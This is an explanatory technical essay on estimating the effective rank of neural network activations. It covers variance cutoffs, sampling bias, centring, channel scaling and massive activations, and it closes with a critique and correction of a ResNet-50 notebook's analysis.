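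They flatten convolutional layers in two ways, depending on the comparison. To compare the same layer at two points in training, or in two copies of a network, they use the channel matrix, which has C vectors with one entry per position per image. The entries match up because the position of a patch is the same in both versions. To compare different layers, whose positions have no natural correspondence, they use the transposed image matrix, which has CHW neurons with one entry per image. They chose each arrangement so they could pair up two layers, not to count features.

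The image matrix takes a lot of computation to analyze because its covariance matrix is so large. For the layer in the table, the covariance matrix has 16,384 rows and columns, one for each channel-position pair, or about 268 million entries. Raghu and colleagues reduce the computation with a Fourier transform, which rewrites each channel's grid as a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies. They prove that the covariance matrix then splits into separate C × C blocks, one for each of the HW frequencies. For this layer, that means 256 blocks of 64 × 64, or about a million entries in total. The proof assumes that the dataset contains every shifted copy of every image and that the layers below use wrap-around edges. For one channel of a ResNet trained on ImageNet, they found that the transformed covariance was approximately diagonal even without the shifted copies.

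These blocks also show how three of the matrices are related. Under the same assumptions, the image matrix keeps all HW blocks. The averaged matrix keeps only the block for frequency zero, up to a scale factor, because a spatial average is the part of the grid that doesn't vary across positions. The covariance of the channel matrix is the average of all the blocks:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{channel}} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{k} \mathrm{Cov}_k$$

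Here $k$ runs over the frequencies. A fine texture and a broad patch of colour contribute to different blocks, but after averaging we can't tell which block a contribution came from. For the wheel detector, each block is a single number, 0 at frequency zero and 1/16 at the other 15 frequencies, so the image matrix has rank 15. The channel matrix contains only the average of all 16 blocks, 15/256.

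Later papers made different choices. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) averaged each channel over all positions when comparing networks trained on real labels with networks trained on random ones.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define their measures on a matrix of examples by neurons, and note that some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has images. They prove that a similarity index unaffected by invertible linear transformations, such as canonical correlation, can't usefully compare such layers. If two matrices each have as many independent rows as there are images, some invertible transformation turns one into the other, so the index must give both the same score.

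The spectrum has a similar problem, since the ordinary rank of an image matrix can equal the number of images. Effective rank fails less completely because it depends on the singular values, which an invertible transformation can change, but it still can't exceed the number of images.

Kornblith and colleagues also trained ten copies of a small convolutional network and tried to match each layer with its counterpart in the other copies. With SVCCA, they found the right layer at most 15.1 percent of the time, and with their own index, linear centered kernel alignment, they found it 99.3 percent of the time. The theorem can't fully explain this gap, because the widest layers in these networks have 16,384 neurons, fewer than the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set. Their index also gives more weight to high-variance directions, while canonical correlation gives equal weight to all the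 directions it receives.

Williams and colleagues returned to the channel matrix and proposed a distance that allows any rotation across channels but only shifts across positions. Unlike the distance based on the image matrix, it separates intact digits from scrambled ones. The best shifts were close to zero, so they dropped the shifts and aligned the channel matrices directly. The resulting distance also settled with fewer images than the one based on the image matrix, which was still rising at 10,000 images, the full CIFAR-10 test set. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) builds on these distances but omits the restriction to rotations across channels.

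Shuffling positions leaves the channel matrix's spectrum unchanged, but the matrix can still separate intact digits from scrambled ones here because a distance between two networks compares their activation vectors position by position. Scrambling the positions in only one network breaks that pairing. An effective rank comes from a single matrix, so there is no pairing to break, and the success of channel matrices in comparing networks doesn't show that their spectra capture spatial structure.

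### What patches recover

A patch matrix preserves some of the spatial arrangement. Each column contains all C channel values from every position in a small window, so the covariance matrix shows how one channel at one position varies with another channel at a neighboring position.

In the corner example, a window of two side-by-side positions gives four numbers, the values of the vertical and horizontal channels on the left and on the right. When the edges are independent, the variances along the four principal components are equal and the participation ratio is 4. In the pictures full of corners, the left vertical channel always equals the right horizontal channel, so the variances are in the ratio 2:1:1:0 and the participation ratio is 16/6, or about 2.7. The patch matrix therefore separates the two sets of pictures, which the channel matrix could not do.

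But the corners lowered the effective rank, because a regular arrangement makes neighbouring values predictable from one another and so appears in the spectrum as redundancy, not as an additional dimension. One could estimate how much arrangement there is by shuffling the positions, recomputing the patch matrix and comparing the two effective ranks, but this wouldn't show how many distinct arrangements the layer represents.

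The result also depends on the window size. A 1 × 1 window gives the channel matrix, and a window covering the whole grid gives the image matrix. One sensible choice is the filter size of the next layer, because a 3 × 3 filter computes its output from the 9C numbers in a 3 × 3 patch. ResNet-50 uses both 1 × 1 and 3 × 3 filters, so the right window would change from layer to layer. Any arrangement wider than the window, such as an eye some distance above a mouth, is still lost.

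Patches also require more computation and more data. For the layer in the table, 3 × 3 patches raise the number of variables from 64 to 576. The covariance matrix becomes 81 times larger, and decomposing it takes roughly 729 times as long, since the time grows with the cube of the number of variables. Garg and colleagues' rule of 100 samples per variable would require 57,600 patches, or 294 images, compared with 25 for the channel matrix. This is an underestimate, because neighbouring patches share up to six of their nine positions and so provide less new information than separate samples would.

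Patches also bring back the problem of counting one detector several times when its feature moves. A 3 × 3 window can contain the wheel in any of nine places, so the single wheel detector gives the patch matrix a rank of 9. Any window large enough to capture how two neighbouring edges are arranged will count a moving wheel more than once.

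## Why use a 99 percent cutoff, and how much does the choice matter?

For a given activation matrix, the cutoff count depends on what share of the variance is kept. Stringer used 99 percent, a common choice. Such cutoffs come from research on comparing and shrinking networks, which aimed to find directions that could be safely discarded, not to measure superposition.

### Where the cutoffs came from

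Raghu and colleagues used a 99 percent cutoff in SVCCA to remove noise before comparing two layers. They illustrate the problem with three sets of neurons. The first has 50 dimensions, the second has the same 50 plus 150 dimensions of noise, and the third has the same 50 plus 150 other useful dimensions. Canonical correlation analysis finds 50 perfect correlations between the first set and either of the others, so it can't distinguish the noise from the useful dimensions. Discarding the weakest directions beforehand removes the noise from the second set and leaves the third intact.

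This argument works only if the noise is weak and the useful directions are strong. It also justifies discarding some weak directions but not choosing 99 percent in particular, since 98 or 99.5 percent would fit equally well.

Garg and colleagues count the components needed to reach a 99.9 percent cutoff in each layer of a trained network, then train a new network from scratch with that many filters per layer. For VGG-16, a plain stack of convolutional layers, trained on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, this reduces the total from 4,224 filters to 1,981 and the first layer from 64 to 11. Accuracy falls only from 94.07 to 93.76 percent.

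They chose 99.9 percent by experiment, calling it a "sweet spot" that saves a lot of computation and lowers accuracy by half a point to one point. They also trained networks sized for lower cutoffs and found that accuracy fell roughly linearly as they kept less variance, so a designer with limited energy available could reasonably pick a lower cutoff.

The smaller network learns new filters, so its accuracy shows that a network of that size can do the task, but not that the original network used only 11 dimensions in its first layer. Stringer's network is also a ResNet, and Garg and colleagues warn that their method does not apply to ResNets, because dimensions removed from one layer can reappear in another layer connected to it by a shortcut.

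Richter and colleagues wanted to find layers that are too wide or that contribute little. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a full-width ResNet-18 had an average layer saturation of 12.1 percent and an accuracy of 79.8 percent. Halving its width raised saturation to 20.7 percent and accuracy to 81.5 percent. At one eighth of the width, saturation was 47.3 percent and accuracy dropped to 77.2 percent. They suggest choosing a network width that gives an average saturation of 20 to 30 percent.

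### Testing cutoffs by projection

Unlike the other two groups, Richter and colleagues tested what a cutoff removes from a network that has already been trained. They inserted an extra layer after every convolutional and fully connected layer except the output. During training, the extra layers pass activations through unchanged and collect the covariance matrix. At test time, each one multiplies every activation vector by

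$$P = EE^{T}$$

where the columns of $E$ are the leading principal components up to the cutoff. This keeps the part of the vector that lies in the space of those components and deletes the rest. The same cutoff applies to all layers at once, and the network gets no further training.

As a control, they projected the activations onto random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. They tested 20 VGG designs of different depths and widths, training each three times on CIFAR-10. Projecting onto the leading components preserved accuracy better than projecting onto random subspaces, and accuracy fell more slowly as the cutoff dropped.

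This comparison doesn't show that principal components line up with features. A random subspace with 13 percent of a layer's dimensions keeps about 13 percent of the variance on average, while the leading components might keep 99 percent with the same number of dimensions. The comparison shows only that deleting most of the signal does more damage than deleting a little of it.

A more informative test is to find the cutoff at which accuracy starts to drop. Richter and colleagues trained many copies of each of several network designs and used a paired t-test to compare the copies' accuracy with and without projection. The table gives the average accuracy loss in percentage points. The last column gives the lowest cutoff they tested at which the p-value was above 0.1, meaning the test found no clear difference.

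| Network | Copies | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.8% | No clear difference at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 15 | 51.2 | 10.7 | 2.6 | gain of 0.2 | 99.5% |
| VGG13 | 26 | 70.3 | 11.2 | 1.8 | gain of 0.2 | 99.6% |
| VGG19 | 40 | 73.5 | 61.8 | 36.4 | 1.1 | 99.95% |
| ResNet-18 | 15 | 43.3 | 19.0 | 8.1 | 0.3 | 99.91% |

With a 99 percent cutoff, VGG13 loses about 1.8 points and VGG19 loses more than 36, although both networks do the same task. Depth is one likely reason, because each projection changes the input to the next layer, and small errors can build up over VGG19's additional layers. Depth can't be the whole explanation, since VGG11 is shallower than VGG13 but has a slightly larger average loss.

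With a 99.95 percent cutoff, VGG19 keeps about 1,841 of its 5,860 dimensions, summed over all layers. Richter and colleagues conclude that one can remove two out of three dimensions without changing performance. The usual 99 percent cutoff keeps only about 765 dimensions, so the cutoff that preserves accuracy gives a count about 2.4 times as high.

VGG13 improves slightly at cutoffs between 99.8 and 99.98 percent, by at most 0.17 points. Richter and colleagues attribute this gain to the removal of directions that are noisy or don't generalise, which gives some support to Raghu and colleagues' reason for discarding weak directions. The gain also shows that projection affects performance even above 99.6 percent, the cutoff at which the slight gain is turning into a loss.

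The required cutoff also depends on how strict the statistical test is. The rule in the paper's method section is to pick the lowest cutoff without a significant difference at the 1 percent level. By that rule, a 99.92 percent cutoff would have passed for VGG19, with a p-value of 0.02 and about 1,653 dimensions.

### What accuracy tells us about features

If the network classifies the test images about as well after the projection as before, the remaining subspaces contain enough information for that accuracy. This is evidence that the discarded directions were not essential to the task, at least while the others were present. But it doesn't show that the number of dimensions equals the number of features.

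A plane can hold two perpendicular features or five arranged in a pentagon, and projecting activations onto it leaves accuracy unchanged in both cases. The experiment tests whether a subspace is large enough to preserve accuracy, so it doesn't measure superposition, which depends on how many features share the subspace.

Unchanged accuracy also does not show that every feature survived. A network may represent the colour of the grass behind a horse without needing it to recognise the horse, so deleting that feature would not change the classification. A rare feature could matter for a few images, and the test could still miss its loss. For VGG13 at 99.6 percent, the spread across the 26 copies is consistent with an average accuracy loss of up to about 0.07 percentage points, or seven images in a test set of 10,000.

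The network does not necessarily need every dimension that remains. One cutoff applies to all layers, so a cutoff high enough for the most sensitive layers may keep more dimensions than the others need. The 1,841 dimensions are enough for VGG19, but a smaller set, chosen differently, might also be enough. Finding out whether the network relies on some of the low-variance directions requires a separate test that removes only those directions.

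### How the count changes with the cutoff

The size of the effect depends on how quickly the variances fall. Suppose a layer has 512 channels and its variances are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/512. They add up to about 6.82, so the cutoff count for a share $\delta$ is the smallest $k$ for which

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{k} \geq 6.82\,\delta$$

The first 17 components explain half the variance, but the rest is spread over a long tail. Explaining 90 percent takes 259 components, and 99 percent takes 479. The table compares this layer with one whose variances fall faster, as 1/i², and with one that has only 30 nonzero variances, all equal.

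| Share of variance | Variances fall as 1/i | Variances fall as 1/i² | 30 equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 259 | 6 | 27 |
| 95% | 364 | 12 | 29 |
| 99% | 479 | 54 | 30 |
| 99.9% | 509 | 278 | 30 |

The participation ratio of the first layer is about 28, because this measure gives little weight to the tail. The layer's entropy rank, calculated from the singular values, is about 410. Depending on which standard definition they chose, someone could therefore describe this layer as using 5 percent or 99 percent of its dimensions.

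The cutoff can also change which of two layers has the higher effective rank. The layer with 30 equal variances has the higher effective rank at 95 percent, but the 1/i² layer does at 99 percent. A plot of effective rank against depth could rise at one cutoff and fall at another, so it's risky to interpret its shape after trying only one cutoff.

The component count is also sensitive to the cutoff in the networks Richter and colleagues trained. Summed over its layers, VGG19 has about 215 components at 90 percent, 339 at 95 percent, 765 at 99 percent and 1,608 at 99.91 percent. ResNet-18 has 421 at 90 percent and 1,728 at 99.91 percent. Raising the cutoff from 90 to 99 percent multiplies the count by 3.6 for VGG19 and 2.5 for ResNet-18, compared with 1.8 for the 1/i spectrum and 9 for the 1/i² spectrum.

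### Squared and unsquared singular values

Computing a share of variance requires adding up squared singular values, but some authors add up the unsquared values, so a 99 percent cutoff can mean different things in different papers.

For the layer whose variances fall as 1/i, using singular values without squaring them raises the count at 99 percent from 479 to 503. This increase is small only because the count is already close to its maximum of 512. At 90 percent, the count rises from 259 to 418. If the variances fall as 1/i², the singular values fall as 1/i, so the unsquared counts for that layer match the first column of the table. Its count at 99 percent rises from 54 to 479 when the singular values are not squared.

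The unsquared count is never the smaller of the two, because squaring gives the strongest components a larger share of the total.

A well-known unsquared definition comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks that estimate the future reward of each action. They define the effective rank of the last hidden layer, whose activations form the matrix $\Phi$ with $d$ columns, as

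$$\mathrm{srank}_{\delta}(\Phi) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \geq 1-\delta\right\}$$

"Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning" sets $\delta$, the share of the sum of singular values to discard, to 0.01. In its networks trained on recorded Atari games, a layer of 512 units often needed only 20 to 100 components to reach the 99 percent cutoff. If the paper had summed the squares of the singular values instead, the counts would have been the same or lower.

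Kumar and colleagues cite *Harnessing Structures for Value-Based Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) for their definition and use the same 99 percent cutoff, but they change both the formula and the matrix. Yang and colleagues square the singular values of a table of estimated rewards, which has a row for each state of the game and a column for each action. Kumar and colleagues use the unsquared singular values of a layer's activations.

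SVCCA is ambiguous on the same point. In the main text, Raghu and colleagues describe keeping 99 percent of the variance, but the formula in their appendix sums absolute singular values without squaring them. Anyone reproducing their counts would have to check the code.

Kumar and colleagues studied the ability of networks to keep learning when trained on targets produced by earlier versions of themselves. They found that effective rank typically collapsed when performance did. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, tested this link on three collections of tasks and found that several other factors could confound it. A low effective rank is therefore hard to interpret, even as a sign of how well a network performs, without knowing what else changed.

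### Thresholds based on noise

Instead of fixing a share of the variance, one could keep the components that stand out from noise. If a layer with C channels contained only independent noise of variance $s^2$ in every channel, the true variances would all equal $s^2$. The estimated variances would spread out around it because the sample is finite. With n samples and a large number of channels, random matrix theory puts the upper edge of that spread at about

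$$\lambda_{+} = s^2\left(1+\sqrt{C/n}\right)^2$$

This result is known as the Marchenko–Pastur law. A component with more variance than $\lambda_{+}$ is unlikely to be noise alone.

The rule works well for the earlier layer with five features in 100 noisy channels, where the 99 percent cutoff counted 83 components. The noise variance was 0.003, so with 32,768 samples the edge is at about 0.0033. The five components that contain features have variances near 1, far above the edge, and the rule counts only those five.

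A cutoff based on noise is harder to justify for a trained network. Most trained image classifiers give the same activations every time they process the same image, so there is no random noise to measure. "Noise" then has to mean variation that doesn't matter for the task, and this variation may not be independent or equally strong in every channel. Neighbouring positions in an image also resemble one another, so the effective number of samples is smaller than the actual number, n.

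Another approach, called parallel analysis, estimates the noise level by shuffling each channel's values separately, which preserves each channel's variance but destroys the correlations between channels. It then keeps only the components that are stronger than their counterparts in the shuffled data. Because this method detects variation that channels share, it can undercount features. If a layer gives each of 100 independent, equally variable features its own channel, the channels are already uncorrelated, so shuffling barely changes the spectrum and the method keeps almost no components.

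### Choosing a cutoff for each layer

Another option is to choose each layer's cutoff by its effect on accuracy. In *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks*, Garg, Koguchi and colleagues search for the smallest input and output subspaces that each layer can use without losing more than a set amount of accuracy, usually 0.1 points per projection. For one layer of a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10, about 200 of 1,024 input dimensions were enough for full accuracy, although they held only 80 percent of the sum of squared singular values.

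This result looks very different from the projection experiment by Richter and colleagues, in which VGG11 lost 10.7 points at 98 percent. The two are compatible because one experiment restricts the input of a single layer, while the other restricts the outputs of all hidden layers at once. The 80 percent figure also may not be a share of variance, because the paper doesn't describe subtracting the average activation.

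Choosing a separate cutoff for each layer keeps the most sensitive layer from determining the cutoff for the whole network. But it still requires an arbitrary choice, now about how much accuracy to lose instead of how much variance to keep. In a vision transformer, an image classifier built without the usual stack of convolutions, allowing a loss of 0.01 points per projection left 76 percent of the parameters, while allowing 0.5 points left 31 percent.

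The losses also add up, so a 50-layer network that loses 0.1 points at each of two projections per layer could lose about ten points in total. The paper relies on further training to recover the accuracy, and the final ResNet-50 scored 79.4 percent on ImageNet, down from 80.1 percent. That is acceptable for compression, but further training can change what a layer represents, so the final accuracy is weak evidence of what the layer represented before.

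The search also requires labels and many test runs, which a fixed share of variance avoids.

### Reporting the whole curve

A simpler option is to plot the cumulative share of variance against the number of components. Garg and colleagues do this for every layer of VGG-16 in their pruning paper. When a curve rises steeply and then levels off, a few components explain most of the variance, and Garg and colleagues suggest that such a layer can lose more filters. A gradual curve suggests that the variance, and possibly the useful information, is spread across more components.

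The cumulative variance curve lets readers apply any cutoff and see how much the count depends on it. For the layer with 30 equal variances, the curve is a straight line that reaches 100 percent at component 30, so there is an obvious place to cut. The curve for the layer whose variances fall as 1/i has no such place, so its count of 479 depends as much on the choice of 99 percent as on the layer.

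Curves take more space than single numbers, which is inconvenient for a network with 53 convolutional layers, like Stringer's. A table of the counts at 90, 99 and 99.9 percent, along with the participation ratio, would keep much of the information. It should also indicate whether the counts use squared singular values.

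## How do sampling and preprocessing change the result?

Even the full cumulative variance curve depends on how many images the researcher used, which images they chose, and how they preprocessed the activations. Some of these choices change the effective rank more than the cutoff does.

### Too few samples

The number of columns in a channel matrix limits its rank, just as the number of channels does. This limit matters most in late convolutional layers, which have many channels and few grid positions. A layer with 2,048 channels and a single position gives one column per image, so the rank measured from 128 images can't exceed 128.

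The participation ratio is also biased well below that limit. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, study a table of P inputs by Q neurons, both sampled at random from larger populations. If γ is the participation ratio of the full population, the value computed from the table is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{sample}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

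The approximation assumes that all three numbers are large and that activation vectors have similar lengths. The 1/Q term matters to neuroscientists because they record only some of the cells in a brain region. In an artificial network we can record every channel, so the 1/Q term drops out, leaving 1/n + 1/γ for n samples.

Suppose a layer's activations vary equally in all 2,048 directions, so that γ is 2,048. With 128 samples, 1/128 + 1/2,048 is about 0.0083, and the measured participation ratio is the reciprocal, about 120. The layer therefore appears to use only 6 percent of its dimensions, even though it uses all of them. The table applies the same formula to other cases.

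| True participation ratio | 128 samples | 1,280 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 48 | 50 |
| 500 | 102 | 360 | 476 |
| 2,048 | 120 | 788 | 1,700 |

With 128 samples, a layer with 500 dimensions looks less than three times as large as a layer with 50.

The bias comes from pairing samples with themselves. The denominator of the participation ratio equals the average squared dot product over all pairs of activation vectors, including self-pairs. If the vectors in the 2,048-dimensional example have length 1, the squared dot product averages 1/2,048 for two different vectors but is 1 for a vector paired with itself. Only one pair in 128 is a self-pair, but these pairs contribute 0.0078 of the overall average of 0.0083. Without them, the average is 1/2,048 and the participation ratio is 2,048, the correct value.

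Chun and colleagues base their correction on this idea, averaging only over distinct samples in both the numerator and the denominator. Centring the data introduces products of up to four samples, so the method needs at least four. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. They also give a version that corrects only for the sampling of inputs, which suits a network whose channels are all recorded. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) use a similar fix to compare layers, setting each example's similarity to itself to zero so that the batch size doesn't affect the score.

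On simulated data with 50 true dimensions, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 across a wide range of sample sizes. Chun and colleagues also tested it on Llama 3, a language model, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected participation ratio was far too low at most layers, although it appeared to rise and fall across layers in roughly the right pattern.

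That last result is less reassuring for convolutional networks. In Llama 3, every layer had the same number of samples, so the bias had a similar source throughout. In Stringer's ResNet-50, the number of columns falls from 32,768 at the first layer to 128 at the last, while the number of channels rises from 64 to 2,048. The bias therefore grows with depth and can create a downward trend by itself.

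The correction works for the participation ratio but not for the cutoff count. A common workaround for the cutoff count, which Chun and colleagues also mention, is to add images until the count stops rising.

### Positions in the same image

The formula treats samples as independent, but positions in the same image are correlated. Suppose that any two positions in the same image have a correlation of ρ in every direction of activation space, and that each image has m positions. Repeating the calculation over pairs shows that n positions bias the participation ratio about as much as

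$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho^2}$$

independent samples would. For 128 images on an 8 by 8 grid, n is 8,192. If ρ is 0.3, the effective number is only about 1,230, or roughly ten per image. A finer grid would hardly help, because at this correlation 128 images can never be worth more than about 1,420 independent samples. More images would.

Chun and colleagues' correction assumes independently sampled inputs, so applying it to every position would leave some of the bias. One could instead take a single random position from each image, or adapt the correction to exclude pairs of positions from the same image.

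### Subtracting the mean

Principal component analysis first subtracts each channel's mean, but this step is easy to skip. Without it, the decomposition splits up the average squared length of the activation vectors, which is the total variance plus the squared length of the mean vector. The larger the mean vector is relative to the variance, the smaller the variance's share of that total.

If the mean carries 90 percent of the energy, the variance makes up the other 10 percent. An uncentred 99 percent cutoff then discards 1 percent of the energy, which is about a tenth of the variance. For the earlier layer with 512 channels and variances falling as 1/i, this lowers the count from 479 to about 260. The participation ratio falls more sharply, from 100 to about 1.2 for 100 equal variances.

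ReLU removes all negative values, so its outputs inevitably have a nonzero mean. If a channel has a Gaussian distribution centred on zero before the ReLU, its mean accounts for about 32 percent of its energy afterwards.

Centring can subtract either each neuron's mean across inputs or each input's mean across neurons, and the two methods generally give different participation ratios. Chun and colleagues recommend the first for studying how a set of inputs is represented, which is the aim here.

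### The scale of each channel

Multiplying all the activations by the same number doesn't change any measure of effective rank, but multiplying a single channel can. For example, 64 uncorrelated channels with equal variance have a participation ratio of 64. Multiplying one channel by 10 multiplies its variance by 100 and lowers the participation ratio to 2.6. Multiplying it by 100 instead lowers the 99 percent cutoff count from 64 to 1.

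Differences in channel scale are a particular problem for measurements taken directly after a convolution. In ResNet-50, a batch normalization step follows each convolution. It subtracts each channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Multiplying a filter's weights by ten greatly changes the spectrum of the convolution's output, but it has almost no effect on the network once the stored statistics are updated to match the new weights, because batch normalization divides the ten out again.

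Measuring after batch normalization avoids this, but the scale of some channels is still arbitrary. If a channel passes through a ReLU and then only into the next convolution, doubling the channel and halving the weights applied to it doesn't change the network's output.

Another option is to divide each channel by its standard deviation before computing the spectrum. This removes the dependence on scale, but a channel that barely varies then counts as much as the one that varies most. Neither choice suits every purpose, so it makes sense to compute the effective rank both ways and see whether the conclusion changes.

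### Before or after the ReLU

The ReLU can change the number of dimensions. In the smallest case of superposition, a single number $x = f_1 - f_2$ stores two rare features. If the next layer has two channels that compute $x$ and $-x$, they are exact opposites before the ReLU, so every measure of effective rank is 1. After the ReLU, each channel holds one of the features, except when both are present and cancel each other. If each feature is present in 5 percent of inputs, the participation ratio after the ReLU is about 2.0.

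The same two features therefore occupy one dimension before the ReLU and two after it. A ReLU can also lower the effective rank, for example by zeroing a channel whose values are always negative.

In a residual network, effective rank also depends on whether activations are taken before or after the shortcut addition. A block in ResNet-50 contains three convolutions, and a shortcut adds the block's input to the output of the third. That output is the change the block makes to its input, while later layers receive the sum. If the block changes only a few directions, the output of the third convolution can have a low effective rank even when the sum has a high one. Nguyen and colleagues' 2020 similarity maps show a related effect. They have a checkerboard pattern because representations taken after the additions resemble one another more than they resemble those inside the blocks.

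### When one component dominates

Centring doesn't help when one direction has most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, subtracted the mean from 65,705 activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, on 88 articles. The first principal component held 5 percent of the variance at the input embedding, 59 percent at layer 2, and 91 to 93 percent at layers 3 to 7. In untrained copies of the model, it never held much more than 5 percent.

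If one component accounts for a share w of the variance, the participation ratio can't exceed 1/w². The first component at layer 4 accounts for 93.28 percent, so the participation ratio there is at most about 1.15, however many dimensions the rest of the variance occupies. A cutoff at 99 percent of the total variance keeps only about 85 percent of the variance outside that component.

Delisle and Tan trace the dominant component to massive activations, which are very large values that appear in a few dimensions at a few positions in the text. In GPT-2, leaving out the first position of each sequence reduced the first component's share from 96.7 to 3.9 percent. In Pythia-160M, the same exclusion reduced it only from 92.4 to 88.2 percent. GPT-2's activations could therefore appear almost one-dimensional or not, depending on whether the sample included the first position of each sequence.

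The same effect appeared in DINOv2, a vision transformer, on CIFAR-100 images. After layer 8, the first component accounted for 96.2 percent of the variance across image patches. It accounted for 4.0 percent in a version trained with registers, which are extra slots where the model can store intermediate results.

These models are transformers, but convolutional networks can have dominant components too. Nguyen and colleagues reported in 2020 that wide or deep ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 contain long runs of layers with very similar representations, mostly in the last two of their three stages. In these layers, the first principal component explains most of the variance. Smaller networks didn't show this pattern on the full dataset, but some did when trained on less data, so the pattern seems to depend on a network's size relative to its training set.

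A small group of images can dominate the first principal component of a layer's activations. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) found that most images project weakly onto this component, while a few project orders of magnitude more strongly than the median. These few images had blue backgrounds in one training run of a 164-layer ResNet and white backgrounds in another run of the same design. Plain blue images activated the network from the first run even more strongly than the photographs did.

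Removing the most dominant 10 percent of images eliminated the similar-layer pattern in all three runs examined and greatly reduced the first component's share. In one run, removing 1 percent was enough. The spectrum can therefore depend heavily on how many images in the sample have blue backgrounds.

Nguyen and colleagues treat each image as one sample, so their first component may not have the same share in a channel matrix. Their networks also differ from Stringer's ResNet-50. Still, the results are a good reason to check the first component's share before interpreting an effective rank.

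### Checking the ResNet-50 tutorial

*Initial explorations*, the notebook that introduced this question, has most of these problems. Stringer fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, reaching 55.8 percent test accuracy. The table summarises the notebook's results for the first layer and for the last convolution of each block, which has the most channels. The number of columns and the highest possible share are calculated from the layer shapes, for 128 images of 32 by 32 pixels.

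| Layers | Channels | Columns | Highest possible share | Reported count | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 64 | 32,768 | 100% | 59 | 92% |
| Stage 1 | 256 | 8,192 | 100% | 139 to 231 | 54 to 90% |
| Stage 2 | 512 | 2,048 | 100% | 229 to 419 | 45 to 82% |
| Stage 3 | 1,024 | 512 | 50% | 25 to 344 | 2.4 to 34% |
| Stage 4 | 2,048 | 128 | 6.25% | 27 to 121 | 1.3 to 5.9% |

The fall in share with depth can't be evidence that later layers learn "more abstract representations", which is Stringer's explanation, because random numbers would produce it too. Nine of the ten convolutions in stage 4 have a single grid position, and so only 128 columns. The count for the 2,048-channel layer, reported as 121 (5.9 percent), therefore could not have exceeded 128 (6.25 percent). If we replaced the activations with independent random numbers, the same code would report about 98 percent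 for the first layer and about 6 percent for this one.

The limit does not explain all the low values. Several stage 3 layers with 1,024 channels have counts between 25 and 29, far below their limit of 512. The 256-channel layers in the middle of the stage 3 blocks have no such limit, but their counts still drop from 169 to as low as 26. The activations in these layers may really vary in few directions, but four features of the code could also have affected the counts.

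The most serious is the order of the axes. The activation tensor arrives as images, channels, height and width, and the code reshapes it with `activation.reshape(activation.shape[1], -1)`. This produces the right number of rows but doesn't move the channel axis to the front, so it cuts the list of numbers in the wrong places. Suppose there are two images, four channels and one position. The first image gives the values 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the second gives exactly twice as much. The correct matrix and the notebook's version are

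$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \\ 3 & 6 \\ 5 & 10 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 5 \\ 2 & 4 \\ 6 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

The correct matrix has rank 1 because its second column is twice the first, while the notebook's version has rank 2. The error can also lower the rank. If the images give 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, 3, 1, 1, the correct matrix has rank 2 and the notebook's version has rank 1.

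The contents of a row depend on the layer. Each row holds two complete images in a layer with 64 channels, and a sixteenth of one image's channels in a layer with 2,048. In a layer with 128 channels, the number of channels happens to equal the batch size, so each row holds exactly one image and the result is a valid matrix of images. The eight such layers, all in stage 2, have counts from 52 to 113, but these describe variation between whole images and are not comparable with a count of channel directions.

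The code also doesn't centre the activations, and the wrong axis order makes this worse. The mean vector adds at most one direction to a correct channel matrix. But in the notebook's matrix for a 2,048-channel layer with one position, the channel means form 16 different rows that repeat for every image, so they can add as many as 16 directions. That could be a large part of a count of 27. Subtracting each row's average wouldn't fix this, because each row mixes 128 channels.

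A third problem is that the code processes ten batches but stores each one under the same name, overwriting the one before, so only the tenth remains. The test images come in a fixed order, so every count uses the same 128 images, on average little more than one for each of the 100 classes.

Finally, the code records each convolution's output before batch normalization, where the scale of a channel is close to arbitrary. Counting one component too few matters little by comparison, since it only changes the count from 122 to 121.

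The interpretation has problems beyond the conflicting readings of high and low rank. Stringer applies the same count to a 128 by 784 weight matrix from a small digit classifier, and calls a value of 113 (the printed output gives 110) a high degree of superposition. A matrix of independent random numbers with that shape would score about 124, so an untrained layer would seem to have even more superposition. The ResNet-50 example of 67 out of 512 channels isn't in the notebook's table, which lists counts of 70 and 62 for the two layers of that shape. Neither count could exceed 128, so the measured share of channels in use could never be more than 25 percent.

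### A corrected procedure

The following steps fix the errors in the code and make the remaining choices visible.

1. Put the network in evaluation mode and record the input to the next convolution. This captures the activations after batch normalization, any shortcut addition and the ReLU. In the standard PyTorch version of ResNet-50, recording the ReLU's output by name is risky, because each block uses the same ReLU object three times and later values can overwrite earlier ones.
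2. Run as many images as possible and join the batches together. If memory is short, keep a few random positions from each image and use more images.
3. Move the channel axis to the front, and only then flatten the other three axes.
4. Subtract each channel's mean over all the samples.
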